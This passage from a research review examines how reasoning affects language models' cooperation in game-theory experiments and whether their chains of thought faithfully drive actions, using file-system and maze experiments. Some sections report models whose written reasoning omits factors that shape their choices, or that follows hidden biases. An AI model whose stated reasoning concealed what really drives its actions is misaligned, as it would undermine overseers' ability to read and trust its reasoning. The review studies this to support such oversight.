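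The prediction step also helped when GPT-4 played with people. In an experiment with 195 participants, it helped them coordinate more successfully with GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes and score higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation but did not change participants' scores. Making a model think about another player can therefore increase cooperation, though the clearest gains came in a game where coordinating was also in the model's own interest.

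### More effort and a formal model

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found a case where more reasoning changed when a model cooperates, rather than how much. They told models to maximise their own points in a prisoner's dilemma and added that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to theirs. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

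The formal model starts from two players who would both defect. If one switches to cooperation, a similar player also switches with probability b. Switching pays 2 points if the other player also switches and 0 otherwise, which averages 2b, while staying with defection pays 1. A player should therefore cooperate when b is above 1/2. This reasoning is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Without information about similarity, all the recent language models defected essentially every time.

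Kundu and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of Gemini 3 Flash. At low effort, the model moved gradually from defection to cooperation as the stated similarity increased, while at high effort it switched sharply at around 50% similarity, as the formula recommends. They collected only ten samples per setting, so the exact shape of the change is uncertain, but the result doesn't fit a general tendency for reasoning to make models selfish.

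The formula describes the other models less well. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. In a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5, contributing is worth 0.5 + b and withholding is worth 1, so the threshold is still 1/2. Only Gemini contributed at high rates above it, while the contribution rates of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 never exceeded 42%. Gemini was good at using the similarity score but not at judging whether it was relevant, since it also cooperated when the score supposedly came from random coin tosses, which carry no information about the other player.

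### Calculation, recall or wording

The simplest explanation for most of these results is that reasoning helps a model work out which choice has the higher payoff, and the model then makes that choice. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) uses this idea to predict that reasoning should move behaviour towards the game's stated incentives, and so increase cooperation wherever cooperating has the higher payoff.

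*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a prisoner's dilemma and in a "harmony game", where cooperating is always the better choice for both the player and the group. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which answered without native thinking, did not cooperate consistently even in the harmony game. The reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated in it. This would be expected if reasoning models calculate which choice is better for them, but the newer models also differ from the older ones in size and training.

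A model might instead recognise the game and recall the textbook answer. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents whose cooperation collapsed appealed to the Nash equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than cooperative agents did. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. With the usual payoffs, recall and calculation lead to the same action. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the parameters and retold the game as a story, Llama and o1-mini largely kept their behaviour, so o1-mini probably wasn't just reacting to familiar wording.

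Raising the multiplier in Li and Shirado's game from 2 to 5 would better distinguish the two explanations. Contributing 100 points would then return 125 to the contributor, so a model that calculates its payoff should contribute, while one that repeats the textbook answer would still keep its points.

Calculation cannot explain everything, however. In the tasks in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents lose nothing by helping each other, but 39.3% of the private thoughts of OpenAI's o3 contained reasoning about withholding or bargaining. The figure was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. o3 also wrote in terms of trade, although the environment had no market. o3 seems more likely to have carried over a competitive way of thinking from other situations than to have calculated an advantage. The paper warns that such thoughts may rationalise choices instead of determining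 them.

The wording of the prompt matters because arithmetic can identify the choice that earns the most points but cannot establish that earning points is the goal. Li and Shirado did not specify a goal, and GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of their prisoner's dilemmas. When Kundu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to maximise its points, it chose between the two actions roughly at random, though the payoffs and the request for reasoning also differed. Smaller changes can also matter. In Akata and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, unless the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

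When the prompt doesn't set a goal, the model has to supply its own, and its training probably influences what that goal is. This would explain why Claude 3.7 kept contributing with thinking on while Qwen stopped. It is also consistent with *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which found that, across 25 models, a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its reasoning capability did.

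Li and Shirado suggest that training with human feedback makes models generous by default, while reasoning techniques introduce a competitive attitude because they originated in poker-playing programs. The first claim is plausible, but the second is harder to accept because Wei and colleagues developed chain-of-thought prompting on problems such as school mathematics, which have no opponent. The evidence better fits a simpler account, in which reasoning makes the payoffs explicit and many models then pursue their own payoff unless their training or the prompt gives them another goal.

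### Models in place of people

Social scientists have begun to use language models as stand-ins for people in simulations. Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023) note in their survey of such work, *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, that realistic agents should make acceptable choices with limited information rather than perfectly rational ones. Encouragingly, *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduced overall patterns of human cooperation without being assigned personalities.

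People contribute 37.7% of their money on average in standard public goods games, according to the human studies cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. GPT-4o's 33% with 15 reasoning steps is much closer to this than its 96% without reasoning. But this agreement is hard to interpret, because a researcher who can move the rate that far by changing the number of steps can probably match a wide range of human results. A match obtained this way is weak evidence about how people decide.

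Li and Shirado liken their results to those of a 2012 experiment by Rand and colleagues, in which people who decided faster contributed more. They acknowledge that researchers still dispute how to interpret that experiment. Even if the interpretation holds, the difference between Claude and Qwen suggests that switching on a model's thinking may not resemble giving a person more time to decide.

Models can also be far more uniform than people. De Melo and colleagues compared their models with human data from an earlier study of a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Once variation due to other factors was set aside, the other player's strategy explained 96% of the remaining variation in cooperation for Claude 3.5 and 72% for GPT-4o, but 18% for people. The reasoning models relied mainly on strategy and reputation, so more reasoning did not obviously restore the variety found among people. *Representational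 Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found that cooperation rises when similar models meet. This may distort results further, because a simulated society made of copies of one model could cooperate more than a mixed one.

Similar behaviour doesn't show that a model and people have the same reasons, either. *What People Almost Did* (2026) points out that different reasoning can produce the same action, and the same reasoning can produce different actions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Llama contributed almost exactly as much as people did, but it relied on rewards where people mostly used punishments. The close match in contributions would therefore be weak evidence that Llama could predict what people would do if punishment were banned.

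Asking the simulated person for reasons does not solve the problem. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) describes a test of ideas for a sunscreen product in which people's reasons helped predict their choices. The reasons models generated for simulated people did not reliably reproduce that connection.

### Factors missing from the stated reasons

A model's written reasoning can also leave out things that influence its choices. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) infer these influences from the model's choices, an approach economists call revealed preferences, and check whether its reasoning mentions them. In their fictional environment, models earn credits to pay for their upkeep, and an instance whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. The model chooses between packages of tasks and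 payments for itself and another model. Changing one detail about the other model shows whether that detail affects the choice.

One such detail was that the other model tended to spend its spare credits on video games. GLM 5.3, whose full chain of thought is visible, treated this partner differently when deciding whether to let it have more of the tasks that models prefer. Perrault and Wilder measured how much GLM's choices differed from those it made with a neutral partner under matching offers. They then split the responses by whether the text gave disapproval of the partner's spending as a reason. If the stated reasons were complete, the change in behaviour should have come mainly from responses that mentioned that disapproval. But GLM did not clearly attribute the change to the video games in its reasoning.

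This was an exception for GLM. When GLM was told that its decisions would be public, for example, most of the change in its behaviour came from responses that mentioned reputation or future favours. Omissions were more common with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but users see only summaries of its reasoning, and the full text may have included the missing factors. Another language model classified the responses, and the researchers agreed with it on 90% of the 50 they checked.

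The choices depend heavily on wording. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted shutdown so that its "continuation" could receive 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a "fork", though the descriptions were otherwise identical. Preferences inferred in this setting may therefore not hold in another.

GLM did not mention the video games in its reasoning, so someone who read only that text would have expected it to treat the two partners alike. Only comparing its choices for the two partners shows that it did not. The reasoning may still have affected those choices. The video games could have influenced what GLM wrote without being mentioned, or influenced the choices alongside the reasoning.

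## A file system with changing locks, where the reasoning is swapped

Perrault and Wilder changed details of GLM's situation and compared its choices with what it wrote, but they didn't change the reasoning. With an open-weight model, an experimenter can also replace the reasoning and see whether the action changes. Mouseli and Moayedi did this in October 2026 with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, working in a simulated file system. In the main test, an agent's history showed that a file was locked, but the reasoning in its prompt treated the file as unlocked. The agent moved the file almost as often as when the file really was unlocked.

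### Working out the locks

The file system has three log files, alpha.log, beta.log and gamma.log, and a file called report.txt. Each file is in the /logs or /archive folder and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to the archive, never touch a locked file, and make sure report.txt is locked at the end. It gives one command per turn for at most eight turns. It can, for example, list a folder (ls), check a file's lock (stat), move a file to the archive (mv) or finish (done).

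The first observation lists the state of every lock. Following commands two, four and six, a background job picks one of the files at random and toggles its lock, so that a locked file becomes unlocked or the reverse. The next observation gives the file's name but not the lock's new state, so the agent has to count the toggles. If the agent last saw the file as locked, it is unlocked after one toggle and locked again after two.

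The table follows a game that Qwen3-8B played without thoughts. At the start, alpha.log was unlocked and the other three files were locked.

| Command | Reply | What the agent can infer |
|---|---|---|
| cd /logs | now in /logs | – |
| ls | beta.log, gamma.log; job toggled gamma.log | alpha.log is already archived, gamma.log is now unlocked |
| stat gamma.log | unlocked | nothing new |
| mv gamma.log | moved; job toggled beta.log | beta.log is now unlocked |
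| stat beta.log | unlocked | nothing new |
| mv beta.log | moved; job toggled beta.log | beta.log is locked again, but already archived |
| stat beta.log | locked | nothing new |
| done | – | – |

The agent completed the task, but it spent three of its eight turns checking locks whose state it could have worked out. It would have done worse by relying on the opening list alone, which would have left both files in /logs. Qwen3-8B made about three such checks per game without thoughts and about one and a half with them.

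### Writing thoughts and keeping them

Thoughts could help with this task in two ways. The agent can work out the locks while writing a thought, before it chooses a command. It can also consult earlier thoughts kept in the prompt, so it may not have to work everything out again. An ordinary ReAct agent does both, so we can't tell which one helps.

Mouseli and Moayedi switched native thinking on or off and separately varied how much of the agent's earlier replies stayed in the prompt. They kept only the commands, the commands and any short notes outside the thought block, or the full replies. Every condition kept all earlier commands and observations in the prompt, so the agent always had enough evidence to work out the locks.

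They counted an attempt whenever the agent tried to move or delete a file that was still in /logs, and a violation whenever that file was locked. The table gives violations as a percentage of attempts, over 500 games per condition for Qwen3-8B and 300 for Qwen3.5-9B.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No thoughts, only commands kept | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| Thoughts, only commands kept | 1.9 | 4.8 |
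| Thoughts, commands and notes kept | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Thoughts, everything kept | 1.4 | 3.4 |

The effect of writing thoughts is the difference between the first two rows, 20.9 percentage points for Qwen3-8B. The effect of keeping them is the difference between the second and last rows, 0.5 points, which could be chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the differences are 10.4 and 1.4 points, but the comparison is less certain because there were fewer violations. Qwen3-8B completed the whole task in about 75% of games with thoughts and 44% without, so the agents with thoughts weren't simply avoiding risk by doing less.

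The study's title, *Computation, Not Memory*, fits its violation rates better than its other results. Keeping earlier thoughts raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 53% to 65%, mainly because the agent more often finished with report.txt locked. When Qwen3-8B could see its earlier thoughts, it wrote about 3,600 characters of reasoning per turn instead of about 8,300, with no more violations. The earlier thoughts may therefore have reduced how much reasoning it needed, even though they hardly changed how often it broke the rule.

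Keeping thoughts also helped in longer games. With sixteen turns and seven toggles, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 28.5% without thoughts, 4.6% when it wrote thoughts but lost them after each turn, and 1.7% when everything stayed in the prompt. Keeping only the short notes made no difference.

Earlier thoughts help an agent more when it doesn't write a new one. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions per model and had the agent give a command immediately, with or without its earlier thoughts in the prompt. Keeping them reduced violations from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B. Some of this reduction came from caution, as Qwen3.5-9B made 24 safe moves with earlier thoughts and no new one, compared with 67 when it wrote a new thought and had no earlier ones.

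Results from other tasks are mixed. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that keeping earlier thoughts improved Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by about 3–5% on multi-turn tool-calling tasks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) also reports gains on long agent tasks. Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Think or Remember*, found that removing earlier thoughts lowered four models' scores on HotpotQA's multi-step questions by between 9 and 23 percentage points. But keeping thoughts lowered average scores in three of the four dialogue tasks in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026). One possible explanation is that the file system is unusually easy to reconstruct. The agent can recover every lock from a few lines of history, whereas an agent answering a long question may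 have to repeat a whole chain of inferences.

### Notes that go out of date

An agent's note can become wrong before the agent uses it. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi looked for points in saved games where the agent's latest note about a file was correct, such as "beta.log is unlocked". They then compared the unchanged prompt with one that had an added announcement that the job had just toggled that file, which made the note wrong. They used 150 such points per model. The toggle locked the file in half of them and unlocked it in the other half.

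They measure update sensitivity by comparing whether the agent moves the file in each version. A point scores +1 if the agent's choice changes to suit the new lock, −1 if it changes the opposite way, and 0 if it doesn't change. Update sensitivity is the average of these scores. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B moved the file, first without the announcement and then with it. The prompt always included the earlier notes.

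| | Toggle locks the file (75) | Toggle unlocks the file (75) |
|---|---|---|
| No current thought | 36 → 31 | 3 → 9 |
| Current thought | 52 → 21 | 0 → 19 |

The sensitivity is (5 + 6)/150, or 0.07, without a current thought and (31 + 19)/150, or 0.33, with one. For Qwen3.5-9B, it is 0.11 without a current thought and 0.31 with one.

An outdated note could be worse than no note. When Qwen3-8B gave its command immediately, it moved the newly locked file 31 times with its notes in the prompt and 10 times without them. The sensitivity scores also understate how well the agents handled the changed locks, because they give no credit for sensibly checking the file first. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote a thought, it checked the newly locked file in 36 of 75 cases and moved it in one.

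Even with a current thought, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file 21 times. One of the researchers read all 21 thoughts and found that each described the file as unlocked. In all of these games, the job had also toggled the same file earlier, and the model had apparently miscounted the changes. The researchers then labelled each announcement with its position, as in "Event after command 4". In a fresh run of both versions, the labels halved the unsafe moves from 26 to 13. They had no clear effect when the agent didn't write a thought, so they probably worked by correcting the reasoning. The action agreed with a mistaken thought in these errors, which makes them unlike a gap between knowing and doing.

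### Filler, a state table and borrowed reasoning

To test whether the content of the thoughts mattered, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and put different text where the agent's thought would go, whereas Bhambri and colleagues had put placebo thoughts only in the exemplars. The table gives violations and attempts. These rates can't be compared with those from whole games because the prompts and the sampling method differ.

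| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, as many as the tokens in the agent's own thought | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Thought from another game | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| Agent's own thought | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

Dots made no clear difference, so extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit. But dots don't reproduce the computation in a written thought, because they contain no intermediate results for the model to use in its next step. Filler can also help some other models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that it can match a chain of thought on certain tasks. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that it raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy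 from 45% to 51% on mathematics problems that the model had to answer without reasoning. But Qwen3 235B, a much larger relative of the models in the file system, gained nothing from filler on arithmetic.

Thoughts from another game match the style of the agent's own, but they didn't lower the violation rate for either model. For Qwen3-8B the rate rose to 82%, mostly because the agent made fewer attempts, not because it broke the rule more often.

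Most surprisingly, Qwen3-8B still broke the rule in about a third of its attempts when the accurate table gave it the answer to the whole counting problem immediately before the command. The table also reduced Qwen3-8B's checks from 155 to 18 and increased its move commands from 79 to 148, so it committed more violations in total than with no text.

Losing track of the toggles is therefore not the main problem for an agent without thoughts. In the full games, Qwen3-8B without thoughts committed 112 violations involving log files. In 106 of them, it tried to move a file even though the last value in its history was "locked" and nothing had toggled the file since. Its own thoughts nearly eliminated such errors, perhaps because they connected the lock to the rule and the rule to a command. This resembles the bandit problem, where Gemma calculated the scores correctly and then often chose the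 wrong button, except that Gemma wrote out its reasoning, so the error could occur within that reasoning.

### Exchanging the reasoning

For the main swap test, Mouseli and Moayedi used pairs of prompts that differed only in the opening lock of one log file, which nothing later in the history mentioned. They combined each history with the model's thought from each version, then had the model give a command. The table shows how many times it moved the file.

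| History | Thought written for | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File locked | File locked | 0 | 0 |
| File locked | File unlocked | 43 | 41 |
| File unlocked | File locked | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| File unlocked | File unlocked | 45 | 41 |

In the second row, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs when given the borrowed thought, even though the history clearly showed the file as locked. When the file was unlocked and the thought matched the history, it moved the file only 45 times, because the agent often had something else to do first. The borrowed thought therefore had almost its full effect. Changing the history while keeping the thought altered the choice in at most two pairs, though it did shift the probability of the command a little.

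This is good evidence for the third criterion of a reasoning-based action, that changing the thought's content changes the action. The model wrote both thoughts, each was coherent, and the action changed in the predicted direction. The result therefore meets the stricter standard in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), which requires an edit to change the answer to the specific one it implies. Okcu and colleagues also found in a grid world that forced actions follow reasoning transplanted from another decision.

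The test was harder when the job had toggled the file's lock once, because the lock was then in the opposite state from the one in the opening list. Without a thought, Qwen3-8B followed the outdated list. Over 122 pairs, it moved the file 17 times when it was locked and 4 times when it was unlocked. With its own thought, it moved the file 4 times when locked and 37 times when unlocked. With the thoughts exchanged, the counts were 39 and 4, so the action still followed the thought.

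Swapping the thoughts after a toggle made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B, but this is not evidence that the model ignored them. Over 303 pairs, it moved the locked file 7 times and the unlocked file 12 times, and the swap reversed these counts to 12 and 7. The model rarely moved the file with either thought, so a swap could not have had much effect. With no toggle, also over 303 pairs, a thought written for the unlocked version led the model to move the locked file 155 times.

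To narrow down which part of the thought the action depends on, the researchers reversed only each thought's explicit statements about the lock, changing "beta.log is locked" to "beta.log is unlocked". This affected whether the agent moved the file in only one pair. In one edited thought, Qwen3.5-9B's list had alpha.log as unlocked, but the conclusion still included "unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone. The command seems to depend mostly on the thought's plan or conclusion, as in the printed bandit example, where the model chose the button named in its conclusion despite the scores above it. But the researchers made the edit after the model had finished its plan, so a statement about the lock could still affect the plan while the model is writing it.

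### Asking about a lock

If thoughts take a lot of compute to generate, a developer might hope to learn what an agent will act on by asking it about the locks. Mouseli and Moayedi added a question about whether a file was currently locked and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Their score is the chance that a locked file rates higher for "locked" than an unlocked one does, with 0.5 being the score for guessing.

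Without a thought, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when nothing had toggled the file since its last stated value. After an odd number of toggles it scored 0.28, well below guessing, because it tended to repeat the outdated value. Its own thought raised this to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 after an odd number of toggles, with or without a thought, even though its thoughts greatly reduced violations. Thoughts can therefore improve a model's actions without improving its answers about the state.

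The answer and the action also depend on different parts of the prompt, so an agent's answer about a lock is a poor guide to what its next command depends on. The researchers copied the model's internal activations from the locked version of a prompt into the unlocked version, one part of the text at a time, and measured how much of the difference in output this reproduced. For the move command in Qwen3-8B, activations at the later parts of the history reproduced up to 57% of the difference. For the answer to the question, most of the effect came from activations at the question's own words.

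### Earlier tests on question answering

These methods derive from two 2023 studies that tested written reasoning on questions rather than actions. According to Lanham and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues changed the prompt to include worked examples that biased the model towards a particular answer. The model's answers followed the bias, but its chain of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention the bias. Perrault and Wilder's test with the video games uses the same logic. However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer.

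Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning instead. They cut it short, replaced it with dots, or inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% was not among the options, it picked 4.67%. On a scale where 0 means that no mistake ever changed the answer, algebra problems scored 0.52 and easy science questions 0.07. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, so the benefit didn't come from information hidden in the exact phrasing.

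*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) helps compare the tests by distinguishing two routes by which information can reach the answer, one through the reasoning and one directly from the prompt. A swap makes the two routes conflict, and in the file system the agent followed the reasoning almost every time. But the swap also favours the reasoning, because the agent received a finished thought and had to give a command at once, whereas Lanham and colleagues' model could notice the mistake as it continued reasoning. An agent able to reason further might have gone back to its history.

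### Other sizes and formats

It is unclear how far these results carry over to larger models. Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 175-billion-parameter model less often than those of a 13-billion-parameter one, probably because the larger model could already answer many of the questions without it. The file system experiment gives weak evidence of the same pattern. Thoughts reduced violations at every Qwen3 size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the reduction was 20.5 percentage points at 8 billion and only 11.5 at 14 billion. But in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, the more capable of two models depended more reliably on its stated steps, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which models trained to reason gave more faithful reasoning than ordinary ones.

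The prompt format also changed the result. Mouseli and Moayedi repeated the games in plain text, without a chat template, on Qwen3-8B and on its base version, which has had no training as an assistant. The base model's violation rate was 32.6% without thoughts, 32.4% with thoughts that disappeared after each turn, and 18.9% with all thoughts kept. In this format, both models mostly stopped reasoning when their history contained only commands, because they continued the pattern in that history, as the ReAct agents did with their exemplars. This is why the base model's results appear to reverse the main finding.

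Both main models come from one developer, and the environment is artificial and small, so the model can always see every past event. In a longer task, a harness may have to delete or summarise old observations. A kept thought could then be the only record of a lock, and memory would matter much more than it did here.

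## A grid world, where the choice is tracked during reasoning

When Mouseli and Moayedi swapped an agent's finished thoughts, its commands changed too. This shows that a thought can direct an action, but not when the agent chooses that action. Okcu and colleagues studied the timing in a small maze by making a model act partway through its reasoning. On average, the model's preferred move changed six times before settling, usually hundreds of tokens before the model wrote its decision. Okcu and colleagues also tried to measure how far the model's moves depart from what it seems to believe and prefer, but those results were less convincing.

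### The maze

The maze is a 9×9 grid drawn in text. The agent has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. It can move left, right, up or down, and a move into a wall or the locked door leaves it where it is. The agent can stand in 39 cells, and there are 142 possible combinations of its position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open.

The agent was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Before each move it received the current grid and a note on whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves or thoughts. Memory therefore played no part, unlike in the file system, and a planning program could calculate the best moves in every situation. The researchers collected 200 trajectories containing 3,194 decisions. The task is well within the model's ability. The set-up comes from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness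 in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which the same model reached the goal in all 100 attempts at a maze of this kind.

### Interrupting the reasoning

For 95 of the trajectories, which contain 1,276 decisions, Okcu and colleagues cut off each chain of thought at up to 80 points, typically 20 tokens apart. At each point they added a fixed answer phrase to force a move, which the agent never carried out. Half of the chains of thought were longer than 1,480 tokens, so most decisions have dozens of these forced moves.

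Before any reasoning, the move that the model would eventually make had an average probability of 0.34, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Part of the difference comes from a bias toward moving right. The starting probability was 0.66 when the eventual move was right and 0.14 when it was up or down. The average probability of the eventual move was 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the final quarter.

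The table compares the point at which the choice settles, when the most probable move stops changing for good, with two others.

| | Median position in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| First mention of a candidate move | 30% |
| Most probable move stops changing | 49% |
| Probability of the eventual move stays above 0.8 | 65% |

The model is therefore not yet confident in its choice when its preference settles, and the settling point can only be identified in hindsight. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preference switched at least once more in 9% of cases. The preference settled later in longer chains of thought. The median settling point was 32% of the way through for the shortest quarter of chains and 60% for the longest quarter.

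Okcu and colleagues could identify a written decision in 753 cases. In all but one, the preferred move settled before the written decision, with a median lead of 523 tokens. This lead is partly due to a strict rule for what counts as a written decision. The sentence has to state a conclusion and name the eventual move, and no later sentence can mention a different move. If the model writes "go up", reconsiders left and then confirms up, only the confirmation counts. Only 37% of decisions settled before the text first mentioned a candidate move, so in most cases a reader would have seen the model discuss at least one move before its preference settled.

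### Cause or commentary

The early preferences were weak and kept changing. If the reasoning were purely an after-the-fact explanation, the forced action would have been the same from the start. The prompt and the answer phrase were identical at every interruption, so only the added text can have changed the probabilities. However, the change may have come from the extra computation rather than the content of the text.

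A purely causal account, in which the model reasons to the end and then chooses, fits no better, because half of the typical chain of thought comes after the preferred move has stopped changing. That half may still matter a little. The agent picks its moves at random according to their probabilities, so raising the preferred move's probability from 0.5 to 0.95 makes the agent choose it much more often.

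The two halves also differ in content. According to labels from a language model, 68% of sentences before the settling point describe the maze, for example by restating where the walls are, compared with 29% afterwards. The share working on a solution rises from 25% to 45%. Both changes are larger than ordinary progress through a chain of thought would produce. The model seems to spend much of the first half turning rows of characters into a usable description, and its preference settles as that description becomes more complete.

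Why the preference switches is less clear. In 46 decisions, Okcu and colleagues also asked the model, after each sentence, whether each neighbouring cell was a wall, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of these changes coincided with any of the six answers becoming right or wrong. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers remained correct. Misjudging the immediate surroundings therefore can't explain many of the bad changes. Misjudging the route might, since the right move depends on walls several cells away, which the six questions don't cover.

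### The belief-action gap

The belief-action gap, a relative of the knowing-doing gap in the bandit problems, is an attempt to put a number on such failures.

The measure uses a belief and a value. The belief, q(s), is the probability that the model seems to assign to being in situation s. It comes from classifiers trained to decode the agent's location, the key and the door from the model's activations. The value, g(s), represents how much the model seems to prefer being in situation s. The researchers infer it from the model's moves by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for values that would make those moves likely.

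If T(s, a) is the situation that follows when the agent makes move a in situation s, the expected value of a move is

Q(a) = Σ_s q(s) · g(T(s, a))

and the belief-action gap for the chosen move a is

R = max_{a′} Q(a′) − Q(a)

This is the expected value that the agent gives up by not making the best move under its estimated belief. A second quantity measures the cost of being unsure about the situation:

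I = Σ_s q(s) · max_{a′} g(T(s, a′)) − max_{a′} Q(a′)

R + I is the agent's total expected shortfall compared with knowing its exact situation and making the best move. In an invented example, Okcu and colleagues give moving right an expected value of 2.47 and moving up 3.95, while an agent that knew its exact situation could expect 5.34. If the agent moves right, the belief-action gap is 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48, the loss from uncertainty is 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39, and the total is 2.87.

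The next table gives the means over all 3,194 decisions. The figures before reasoning are for a move forced straight after the prompt.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Cost of uncertainty (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total shortfall | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs, even though the beliefs themselves become less precise.

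### Does the gap really shrink?

The main difficulty is that the values before and after reasoning come from two separately fitted models. In situations not used for fitting, the first model correctly predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves and the second 45.2%. Guessing randomly among the four possible moves would score 25%. The moves made without reasoning were heavily skewed towards some directions, so always predicting the most common one might well have beaten 29.2%.

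The gap is meant to measure how far the agent departs from its own preferences. If the value model barely predicts the agent's choices, many of those choices will look like departures whatever the agent preferred. The drop from 0.467 to 0.268 may therefore reflect a better-fitting value model rather than more consistent behaviour. Okcu and colleagues caution against comparing the two accuracies directly, but comparing the two gaps depends on the same two models. Scoring both sets of moves with the same values would be a fairer test.

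The estimated beliefs cause a similar problem. The classifiers found the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. When a belief is spread over more cells, the expected values of the four moves tend to become more alike. This lowers R and raises I even if the agent's moves stay the same. About half of the fall in R does reappear as a rise in I. In situations the classifiers had not been trained on, the total shortfall fell only from 0.700 to 0.670.

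Describing the agent as uncertain of its position is also odd, since the grid is in its prompt. When the researchers asked the model directly about the neighbouring cells in 15 decisions, it always correctly identified which were blocked, while the classifiers were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. The "cost of uncertainty" must therefore partly reflect information that the classifiers fail to decode. Arghal and colleagues found a similar loss of map information after reasoning, while decoding of the next move improved from 41.5% to 66.5%. They suggest that the model's activations shift from representing the maze towards selecting the move.

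Three decisions provide simpler evidence of a gap. In each, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked, yet moved that way. This evidence doesn't rely on estimated values, but there are only three cases, and the question may have led the model to look up something it hadn't used when choosing.

### Changing the text

Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning between decisions that had ended in different moves. In 396 pairs, they gave the model the prompt from one decision and the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from the other, then forced it to choose a move. At all three lengths, the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning had an average probability between 0.60 and 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the decision that supplied the prompt.

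This agrees with the swap tests in the file system, though this test is less tightly controlled because the borrowed reasoning may describe an agent in a different position. The grid in the prompt also still had some influence on the model's choice. With 90% of the borrowed reasoning, the model chose the borrowed move in 68.9% of pairs, compared with 98.5% when the prompt and the reasoning agreed.

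The result for the shortest excerpts is surprisingly strong. A tenth of a borrowed chain of thought gave its eventual move a probability of 0.6, while in the tracking experiment the first tenth of the model's own reasoning gave the eventual move only about 0.35. The pairs may not be typical of all decisions. If many of the borrowed chains ended in a move to the right, the model's tendency to move right would also inflate the 0.6 figure.

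In a second test, the researchers added one sentence to the model's reasoning, saying that the model had looked at the grid again and found that the second most probable move was correct. The forced action switched to that move every time when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the interruption alone doesn't explain the effect.

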